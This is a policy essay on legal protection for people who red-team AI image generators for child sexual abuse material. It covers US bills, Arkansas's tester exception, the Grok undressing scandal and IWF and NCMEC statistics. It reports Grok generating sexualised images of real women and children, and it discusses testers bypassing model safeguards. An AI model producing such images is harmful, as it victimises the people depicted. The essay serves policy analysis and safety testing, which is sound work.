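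Federal law sets no time limit for prosecuting most CSAM felonies, so a tester who relied on a comfort letter would also have to trust future administrations to honor it. A court might refuse to punish someone who had followed official advice, but few employees would want to risk prosecution to find out.

A company could also make a private agreement with the Justice Department. Pfefferkorn objects that this would not scale, because each company would have to negotiate its own agreement. Large firms with experienced lawyers would probably get them first.

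Pfefferkorn therefore prefers a short, narrow statute modelled on the REPORT Act. That law, which lengthened the time companies must keep reported files, passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House on a voice vote. A safe harbour may be harder to pass. Pfefferkorn says some people in Congress see it as a favour to large technology companies they think deserve punishment. It would also permit companies to do something most voters would find repellent, whereas the REPORT Act gave them a new duty.

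### How far the comparison with hacking goes

Pfefferkorn's main precedent comes from computer security. Researchers who look for flaws in software used to risk prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, even if they meant to report what they found. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and who try to avoid harming anyone. It does not cover people who act in bad faith and call it research, such as those who look for a flaw in order to extort the owner.

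Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026) quotes Pfefferkorn, who points out that the department acted only after major hacks by Russian adversaries and writes that "the same dynamic is happening now" with AI. In both fields, only the defenders obey the law. Their actions can look identical to the attackers', so a law that doesn't distinguish by purpose treats both groups alike.

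The comparison is weaker for the material a test produces. A researcher who finds a software flaw may usually write it down, keep the notes and send them to the manufacturer, but a successful CSAM test produces an image that is illegal to possess. The notes lose much of their value to criminals once the manufacturer repairs the flaw, while the image is just as harmful after the developer has fixed the model. If it shows an identifiable child, a leak could hurt that child for years.

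Another difference is that a company's consent can make a hacking test of its own system lawful, but a developer's consent can't make generating CSAM lawful, even on its own computers. Hacking is a crime largely because the hacker lacks permission, and many companies invite outsiders to attack their software and pay them for the flaws they find. The 2022 policy therefore mainly helps outsiders who test without permission, while a CSAM safe harbour would first have to protect a company's own staff.

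A false claim of research is also more tempting in CSAM testing than in hacking. Someone who breaks into a bank's computer while posing as a researcher still has to steal something to profit, but an offender who generates CSAM under the pretence of testing already has what he wants. A safe harbour for CSAM testing therefore needs stricter conditions than the hacking policy, which relies heavily on prosecutors' judgement of good faith.

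The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that copyright law and the Justice Department's hacking policy both protect security researchers, while good-faith AI research lacks a clear safe harbour. Copyright law restricts bypassing digital locks, and its exception for security research probably does not cover AI research done for other purposes. A researcher who bypassed a model's controls to see whether it would sexualise children could struggle to argue that such output was a security flaw.

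### OpenAI's request

OpenAI has supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would clearly protect responsible reporting and efforts to detect and reduce harmful AI-generated content. In its April 2026 blueprint, OpenAI made a broader request for every state to create a safe harbour for good-faith efforts to detect and report child exploitation, preserve evidence, conduct safety research and red teaming, and develop protective technology. It also asked federal policymakers to clearly protect good-faith red teaming that involves images, and to involve the Justice Department.

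The attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah welcomed the blueprint as a whole in its foreword. They chair an AI task force that has OpenAI as an industry co-chair. They did not mention the safe harbour, so their support does not show that prosecutors accept that proposal.

The same document recommends that states make clear that a person who deliberately prompts a model for CSAM commits a crime even if the model refuses. This would help prosecutors charge offenders whose requests a filter had blocked. It would also put testers at greater risk, because a tester would commit the offence by typing the request, even if the filter blocked it. If states adopted this rule without the safe harbour, testers could face prosecution even for testing a prompt filter.

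OpenAI says the safe harbour should not shield "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct". Excluding negligence would put pressure on companies to secure their test images. But excluding unlawful conduct could leave testers unprotected, since generating CSAM is unlawful unless the safe harbour covers it. A legislature would have to list the offences the safe harbour covers, as Britain did, and exclude all others.

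### The Arkansas exception

Arkansas has already added an exception for testers to its criminal law. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences related to child sexual abuse* reports that the governor signed House Bill 1877 on 22 April 2025. The law bans possession of computer-generated images that an ordinary person would take for pictures of a real child in sexually explicit conduct, but exempts material viewed during good-faith AI safety evaluations.

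Arkansas Legislature's *HB1877* (2025) defines "adversarial testing" as red teaming or a similar exercise "in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an artificial intelligence developer". The purpose must be to find out whether and how a model could behave badly, to stress test its safeguards, or to conduct other structured evaluations set out by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The collaboration requirement excludes a man who generates images alone at home and later claims to have been testing, but also an academic whose work the developer has not approved.

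The Arkansas exception removes the risk of state charges for a test it allows, but a company in Little Rock could still face federal charges, which are the more serious risk. US states and the federal government each have their own criminal law, and a state can only make exceptions to its own. Many states have legalised cannabis for adults, for example, but possessing it for recreational use is still a federal crime.

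If Congress protected testers only from federal charges, a local prosecutor might still charge them under state law. By August 2025, 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to figures OpenAI took from the campaign group Enough Abuse. Congress could prevent such charges by stating that its safe harbour overrides state offences, though some states would probably object. Otherwise, a company would need to run its tests in a state with its own exception for testers.

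### What Congress has considered

None of the main federal bills on AI and CSAM from 2025 and 2026 would let a developer generate an abusive image to test a model. The closest is the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in July 2025. It deals with an earlier stage, searching training data for CSAM.

The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give NIST a year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in datasets that developers or data collectors scrape from the web. Anyone who followed the framework would be protected from lawsuits over this work unless they engaged in intentional misconduct, acted with gross negligence, malice or reckless disregard for a substantial risk of injury, or broke the federal law against using real children to produce such images.

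The protection applies to a "cause of action", which normally means a civil claim, and the bill does not mention criminal charges. It would make a developer safer from lawsuits when it searches billions of scraped pictures and reports what it finds, but it would not help an employee who fears prosecution for testing the finished model. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legilist's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* lists no later action.

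Another bill, U.S. Congress' *Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act of 2025* (2025), would increase testers' legal risk by abolishing the defence that nobody used an actual minor to produce a picture. Developers can already find this defence hard to prove, but without it a tester could face child pornography charges over a realistic image even if the child shown certainly did not exist. A court might strike the change down for images that are not obscene, given the Supreme Court's 2002 decision on virtual images. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 1283*, the bill is with the House Judiciary Committee.

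The Safe Cloud Storage Act, which would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies, has made more progress. Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* records that the Senate passed an amended version in May 2026 and that it then reached the House. The vote suggests that senators will protect companies that handle this material if the task is narrow and clearly serves the police, though the bill doesn't cover testing. Congress gave NCMEC's vendors similar protection in the REPORT Act.

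Other proposals would expose companies to more lawsuits. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin were adding the STOP CSAM Act to the annual defence bill, according to MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026). The act would let victims sue companies that host CSAM. A developer facing such suits would have more reason to look for its model's weaknesses, but also to avoid keeping records of them.

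Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Supporters of a safe harbour will therefore probably need a new bill in the next Congress, whatever happens to the existing ones.

### Researchers outside the companies

University researchers and other outsiders face the same criminal law as a company's staff, plus two further obstacles. A developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, so the developer can close a researcher's account. Outsiders also usually have access only to the finished product. If it refuses a request, they cannot tell whether the model, the prompt filter or the final image check stopped it, so they can miss a weakness in one layer when another blocks the request.

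OpenAI reports users to NCMEC and bans them if they try to generate CSAM. A researcher who tested the public version of its image generator for such material could therefore be questioned by the police, which is a more serious risk than losing an account.

In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues tried to solve the problem of access with an open letter asking AI companies to make two promises to good-faith researchers. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action against researchers who followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the research. The letter covered AI safety research in general and focused on models with millions of users.

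Companies were slow to respond. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) reported that none of the seven leading developers it assessed yet offered comprehensive protection. Some developers give selected researchers access, but this lets the company choose who examines its product. Klyman and colleagues think few companies help outside testers because they fear exposing flaws in their products.

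Outsiders who want to test a commercial generator for CSAM need protection from prosecution and assurance that the company will not close their accounts. The 2024 proposal would not make this testing legal even if every developer accepted it, because a company cannot promise that prosecutors will not charge a researcher. A criminal safe harbour would not require the company to keep the researcher's account open. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress create a safe harbour for research on generative AI platforms, which could address terms of service by statute. Researchers testing an open-weight model need no account, so criminal law is their main obstacle.

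Current proposals on CSAM mostly exclude outside testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, OpenAI's request covers "providers", and Arkansas requires collaboration with a developer. These limits keep impostors out, but they also let a developer decide whether independent testers may check its claims, and a company with weak safeguards has the most reason to refuse.

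### Which conditions would separate testers from offenders

Pfefferkorn acknowledges the fear that offenders would pose as safety workers. A safe harbour's usefulness depends on whether its conditions exclude these offenders without excluding the people it should protect. The table applies five possible conditions to an employee testing the company's own generator, a university researcher testing it from outside, and an offender who has generated images at home and claims to be doing research.

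| Condition | Company employee | University researcher | Offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration with the government | Simple for the employer to arrange | Possible if universities may register | Fails unless he registered before he started |
| Advance notice of each test | Easy for planned tests, slow for daily ones | Easy, if the notice goes to the government | Cannot invent the excuse after an arrest |
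| No retention of images | Makes results hard to recheck | Makes a weakness hard to prove to the developer | Can look at the images and then delete them |
| Independent audit | Affordable for a large company | Needs the university's money and staff | Very hard to pass at home |
| Reporting of results | Useful, but may create evidence for lawsuits | Gives the developer a chance to fix the model | Can write a plausible report |

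Registration would do the most to expose offenders who claim to be testers. The police could check whether a suspect was registered when he made the images, so a court wouldn't have to decide what he was thinking at the time. Few offenders would volunteer for a background check, and those who did would draw attention to themselves. Advance notice works in much the same way, but it would be a poor substitute for registration if nobody read the notices.

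Limiting protection to employees and contractors is a weak safeguard, because an offender could set up a company and employ himself. The PROACTIV bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes or produces an AI system and makes it commercially available, "whether for profit or not". If a safe harbour borrowed that definition, someone who offered a small image model online might qualify. An American statute also could not protect contractors abroad from prosecution in their own countries, and Pixel Envy notes that AI companies often outsource red teaming to workers in developing countries.

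Some offenders may also hold real jobs at registered companies, and registration would not catch those without a criminal record. Audits could catch them if companies logged each prompt, the number of images it produced and who opened them. An auditor could then see whether an employee had generated far more images than the test plan required or kept returning to old ones. Congress could model these audits on the annual independent security audit it already requires for NCMEC's vendors.

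Banning testers from keeping images in order to prevent leaks would do little to stop an offender, who may only want to view them and could cite the ban to explain missing files. It would also make honest testing less reliable, because a second reviewer could not check a borderline decision and engineers could not run a repaired filter on the images that the old one had missed. A better rule would let testers keep images on a secure, isolated computer for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and then require them to delete the images and record the deletion.

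Providers must keep what they report to NCMEC for a year, so a developer that found an abusive image in its own test might have to keep it under one law and delete it under another. Congress would need to say which rule applies to test images. It could also have testers report totals and weaknesses separately from ordinary reports, so that thousands of deliberately generated images stay out of the queue NCMEC uses to find children in danger.

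Companies may also hesitate to report failures that victims' lawyers could later use against them. Congress could keep the reports confidential for a limited time while the developer fixes the model. Permanent secrecy would be harder to justify, because a company could then learn that its generator produces CSAM, do nothing and face no consequences.

Congress would also have to decide who must prove that a test met the conditions. The existing protection for people who promptly destroy or report fewer than three images is an affirmative defence, so prosecutors can bring charges and the defendant has to prove at trial that it applies. Such a defence might satisfy a company's lawyers but not an employee who fears arrest. A rule that bars charges against registered testers, unless prosecutors have evidence of a serious breach, would give employees more confidence. Without registration, the rule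 would be too generous, because prosecutors would have to disprove every offender's claim that he was testing a filter before charging him.

Strict conditions would be hardest on university researchers, because a single academic cannot easily pay for an isolated computer, an audit and psychological support for reviewers. One solution is to register a few university laboratories that visiting researchers can use under supervision, much as the Data Airlock lets researchers work with police images. The government could choose these laboratories without asking the developers whose models they will test. Congress would still have to require developers to give the laboratories access to models that run only on the developers' own computers.

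## What more testing would achieve and what it would risk

A safe harbour or a British authorisation would be worth its risks only if it led to tests that prevented abuse. The best-known public failure of an image generator gives some evidence on whether those tests need illegal content.

### The Grok scandal and the tests that could have foreseen it

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. From May 2025 some users replied to women's photographs by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or lingerie, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. By late December this had become a craze, and some users were doing the same to pictures of children.

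One analysis of 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January found that about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Another estimated that in early January users were getting 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. Grok's separate website and app produced more explicit material. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, examined 800 items from there and judged that almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young people in sexual activity. The group could examine only the items it recovered, so the share may not hold for everything Grok made.

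xAI's repairs left gaps. On 9 January it limited Grok's picture replies on X to paying subscribers, but other users could still alter photographs with X's editing tool or on the website and app. On 14 January it announced that X users could no longer put real people in revealing clothes, yet verified users still could, as could anyone on the website or app. People were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June.

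Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. By early March, Irish police had 244 investigations under way, about half of them related to CSAM. Three teenagers in Tennessee sued xAI over abuse images a user had made from pictures of them. According to Techdirt, police also arrested people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after X had reported them to NCMEC.

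xAI could have foreseen most of this without creating an illegal image. Adult volunteers could have supplied ordinary photographs of themselves, and testers could have checked whether Grok would undress them. Repeating the test on X, the website and the app in January would have shown that the repairs were incomplete.

Lawful tests could have covered children too. A developer can bar its image editor from changing the clothes of anyone who looks under 18. Testers can then give the editor a photograph of a child, with the parents' consent, and ask it to change the child's winter coat. If it does, the safeguard has failed, but nobody has made an abusive picture. Such a broad rule would be easy to test, though it would annoy some parents.

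Tests with illegal content could have answered the narrower question of how often an image generator produces sexual images of children from written requests alone. A generator might do this even if the same company's image editor refused every request to change a child's clothes. Only a test that risks creating those images can measure the rate directly.

Pfefferkorn used the Grok scandal to argue for a safe harbour, but it is better evidence that a company may fail to run the tests it is already allowed to run, or fail to act on what it knows. Techdirt reports that Musk joined in the craze by having Grok put his own face on a picture of an actor in a bikini. Grok was posting the images publicly on X, so a lack of test results can hardly have been the main obstacle to fixing the problem.

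Internal records disclosed in the lawsuits could change this assessment. If they showed that xAI had tested Grok on adult volunteers and fixed the problems it found, but had dropped a planned test for CSAM because its lawyers feared prosecution, the scandal would be a strong argument for a safe harbour. If they showed that nobody had run even the test on adult volunteers, a legal duty to test would probably have helped more than immunity.

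The IWF wants binding laws that make companies build "tools which cannot be abused this way", as its head of policy puts it in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Testing cannot prove that a tool meets that standard, but Britain's authorised testers could find out whether illegal-content tests reveal weaknesses that lawful tests miss. They could run lawful tests on a generator first, let the developer fix every weakness found, and then test it for CSAM. If they repeatedly found no further weaknesses, the case for creating illegal images would be much weaker.

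### Generators that offenders run themselves

xAI could change Grok at any time because Grok runs on its own computers. Many offenders avoid such services. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for people who generate CSAM. IWF analysts have seen dark-web forums ban users who try to make it with hosted models, because the company might keep records that identify them. On one forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 adapted models, including some that imitated identified abuse victims or child actors.

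In a paper on the harms of AI-generated CSAM, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) call the arrival of open-source image generators in 2021 and 2022 "a significant step-change". A similar change may have happened with video in 2025, when several open-source generators came out and the IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos, up from 13 in 2024.

None of this shows what share of AI-generated CSAM comes from open-weight models. The forums that IWF analysts watch attract people who worry about being traced, so open-weight models are probably overrepresented there. Reports to NCMEC have the opposite bias, because hosted services can report their users but nobody reports a person who generates images offline. NCMEC counted more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of users who uploaded a file and wrote a prompt to try to generate CSAM, so many people do try hosted services. It also knows of pupils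 using "nudify" apps on pictures of their classmates. These pupils probably take less care to hide than members of a dark-web forum, and better safeguards on popular apps might stop many of them.

Testing an open-weight model before release can still be useful, because the developer can decide not to release it. Testers would have to adapt the model as offenders do, since testing with prompts alone would measure only the unaltered version. If the model failed, that would be a good reason to keep it on the developer's own computers. Passing would be less informative, because offenders might adapt the model in ways the testers had not tried.

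Pre-release tests also come too late for models that people have already downloaded. Hosting sites and police need ways to recognise dangerous files among these models. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) investigates how to tell whether someone adapted a model with illegal images, without generating any pictures and even if the person has disguised the prompts that trigger illegal output. Like Gaussian probing, this check can help after the original developer has lost control of the model.

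The IWF cites an estimate that open-source models are several months behind hosted ones, and experts warn that the gap is narrowing. Tests of today's hosted models may therefore show what offenders will soon be able to do offline.

Police could supply much of the missing evidence by recording which generator each offender used. If most had used hosted services, better testing of those services could prevent a lot of abuse. If nearly all had used open-weight models that were several years old, even perfect tests of new models would achieve little for some time. Governments would then do better to spend money on finding adapted models and the people who share them than on testing new ones.

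### What the IWF's figures count

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as CSAM in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These totals exclude videos. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded the child's sex.

The longer trend is less steady than this comparison suggests. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 combined. Of these, 8,029 were from 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images.

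| | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | about 7,000 | about 4,500 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | not included |

The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, then rose again. IWF analysts say some offenders may have switched to video as the tools improved. The 2026 figure is high for six months, but "40% more than last year" partly reflects a low number in 2025.

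The totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports to them. AISI mentions a study in which the IWF found 3,512 AI-generated abuse images on one dark-web forum in one month. If the IWF had searched one more forum of that size in 2025, its count of still images for the year could have risen by more than three quarters.

AI-generated material makes up a small share of what the IWF finds, though a much larger share of videos than of reports. In 2025 it appeared in 491 of about 312,000 confirmed reports, or 0.16%. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, 3,443 of 63,682 criminal videos were AI-generated, or 5.4%. The IWF put 65% of the AI-generated videos in its most severe category, compared with fewer than half of the other videos.

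### What NCMEC's AI-related reports count

NCMEC's figures are far larger, but most of the reports in its highest total did not involve generated images. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had searched the data it was collecting to train AI models.

*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star, quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had compared files with the hashes of known abuse images. It had chosen a loose threshold to miss as little as possible, and expected many false positives.

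There were more false positives than anyone outside Amazon seems to have realised. Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley in April that people had since reviewed the 1,098,047 detections and confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM, a precision of 0.4%, or about one correct detection in 251. Amazon withdrew the other reports and says it has added filters that greatly reduce false positives. The original reports did not help with the real cases either, because they contained almost nothing about where the files came from. NCMEC told the company that they were "inactionable".

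The form that companies use to report to NCMEC made the confusion worse. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* says that it has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies use to mean different things. One company might tick it for a newly generated image, another for a written request and another for an old photograph in training data. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with this box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Pfefferkorn concludes that at least 78% of the 485,000 involved no AI-generated CSAM, although news coverage had presented them as a flood of it. Kale and colleagues make the same mistake by describing more than 440,000 reports from that period as being about AI-generated material.

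In May 2026 NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page of statistics and advice, divided the 2025 reports as follows.

| What the report was about | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| Other companies' training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and writing a prompt to try to generate CSAM | over 30,000 |
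| Users altering a CSAM file with AI, or otherwise using AI on it, without a written prompt | over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as in chats | over 3,000 |
| AI's role unclear | over 133,000 |

By August, the total on NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* had fallen to "more than 400,000" and the page no longer mentioned Amazon. Without the reports that Amazon withdrew, the earlier total of 1.5 million would be about 406,000, so the withdrawal probably explains the new total. However, the number of reports in which AI's role was unclear had risen to more than 200,000, and NCMEC did not explain why.

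NCMEC also says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI CSAM. This appears to be the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 in the table. If so, in about 80% of these reports somebody gave an AI tool an existing abuse file without a written prompt. Some of these users may have wanted a new image, but the figure does not show how many got one.

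NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos between 2023 and 2025. The companies that sent them had marked only about 11,000 as AI-generated. NCMEC labelled 14.6 million files in 2025 alone, so even if all 158,000 had arrived that year, they would have been about 1% of the files it labelled. The true share could be higher, because staff may mistake the most realistic images for photographs.

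Misleading percentages still circulate. Childlight, a child-safety research institute, calculated that AI-related reports to NCMEC rose by more than 8,400% between 2023 and 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). Childlight warns that reporting practices can make it look as if abuse has surged. It recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of real children and mixtures of the two.

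The corrected figures weaken the argument that Congress or Parliament must act at once to stop a surge in AI-generated CSAM. The harm is still not trivial, since NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of such material. A yearly count of confirmed AI-generated files, taken from the same sources with the same search effort, would be a better guide to how urgent the problem is. Waiting for better substitute tests would be hard to defend if that count doubled every year, but lawmakers would have time to see how the British scheme works if the count stayed flat while many more people used image generators.

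### What the work does to testers and reviewers

Viewing CSAM can cause trauma, and Kale and colleagues see a similar risk in the "psychological demands of adversarial assessment". Testers have to imagine what an offender would ask for, which may be distressing even when the model refuses every request. Reducing people's exposure is one of the open problems Kale and colleagues set for AI researchers.

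Hotlines already spare their staff a lot of exposure by recognising repeated files automatically. In 2025, companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were distinct, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were distinct. Once NCMEC has labelled a file, software recognises further copies, so staff do not have to look at each of the roughly 34 million repeats. Analysts still see the worst material more than once, because they review each file at least three times before adding its hash to the list for companies.

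This method is of little help in testing a generator, because nearly every image a generator produces is new. A classifier could sort the images, but somebody would have to check for any it missed. Suppose a laboratory generates 10,000 images and a classifier flags 200. Reviewers could look at those 200 and a random 1,000 of the rest. If they found two abusive images among the 1,000, they could estimate that the classifier had missed about 20. The estimate would be rough, but they would have viewed 1,200 images instead of 10,000.

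A laboratory could also blur images or show them in greyscale, and let reviewers reveal more detail only when they need it. That should make most of what they see less vivid, but a reviewer may have to remove the blur to judge a person's age. Rotating staff shortens each person's exposure but spreads it across more people. These measures can reduce exposure but may not prevent trauma, so a laboratory should measure its staff's health as well as their viewing time.

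Leaving a generator untested also exposes people to abusive images. If offenders use it to make CSAM, hotline analysts and police officers have to look at the results. A test that created 100 images but kept 1,000 others from reaching a hotline would reduce the number of images people have to view, though testers would have to do some of the viewing.

Britain could collect good evidence on harm to testers from the start. Authorised testers and colleagues who do other kinds of security testing could complete a standard questionnaire on trauma symptoms before their first test and every six months afterwards. If the two groups stayed about equally healthy, harm to staff would be a weak objection to the scheme. If many authorised testers became ill despite blurring, rotation and counselling, the government should allow illegal-content tests only for questions that lawful tests cannot answer.

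### Leaks, false claims and the interests of survivors

A testing laboratory could leak abusive pictures or, usually worse, a model that generates them. The IWF explains that adaptor files are small, easy to copy and usable offline, so nobody can reliably remove them once they spread. Some threads on dark-web forums where offenders share models have had tens of thousands of views, so people would quickly start using a leaked model.

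Deleting everything straight after a test would reduce this risk, but some records are worth keeping. Amazon was able to withdraw its false reports and give NCMEC some web addresses for the confirmed images because it still had enough information to check its detections.

Several years of audited testing without a lost file would weaken the objection that authorised testing risks leaks. A single leak of a model that can generate abusive material should count heavily against such testing, because the effects could last for decades.

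Arkansas's exception for AI safety testing became law in 2025, so cases there may show how often offenders would falsely claim to be testers. If defendants often made that claim and won acquittals, legislators elsewhere would have good reason to reject a similar exception. The fear of false claims would look exaggerated if such claims were rare, or if they failed because no developer would confirm them.

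Careless testing could do the most harm to the people who appear in abuse images. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, cited by the IWF, nearly 70% of survivors constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% had already been recognised. Two thirds described the endless circulation of the images as a central cause of their trauma. A laboratory that kept its images sealed would not add to that circulation, but its staff would still be new viewers.

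AI also raises other fears for people whose images have been misused. A survivor known as Megan told the Guardian that altered images of her "could give the false impression it was not harmful". Mara Wilson, a former child actor whose picture people used in abuse images, has written of "losing control of one's own narrative". A tester who generated a new image of a known victim would also be making a decision about her without her consent, however good the reason.

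Offenders have trained freely available models on images of a woman whom the IWF calls Olivia, who was sexually abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. Running one of these models in a test could easily create new abuse images of her. Laboratories should therefore examine such models with methods that produce no pictures, and the rules for authorised testers could forbid generating images of identified victims.

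But survivors could also benefit from tests that stop a popular generator from producing new images of them. Megan and Wilson were describing what offenders do, so their words do not show whether survivors would accept testing in a secure laboratory. Kale and colleagues advise AI companies to ask survivors about the use of training data from which filters have removed only some of the abuse images. Governments should ask them about testing too, and explain who would see the images and when the laboratory would delete them. If most survivors still objected, that would be a strong reason to rely on lawful substitutes wherever possible. If most supported the tests, opponents could no longer assume that survivors want a complete ban.
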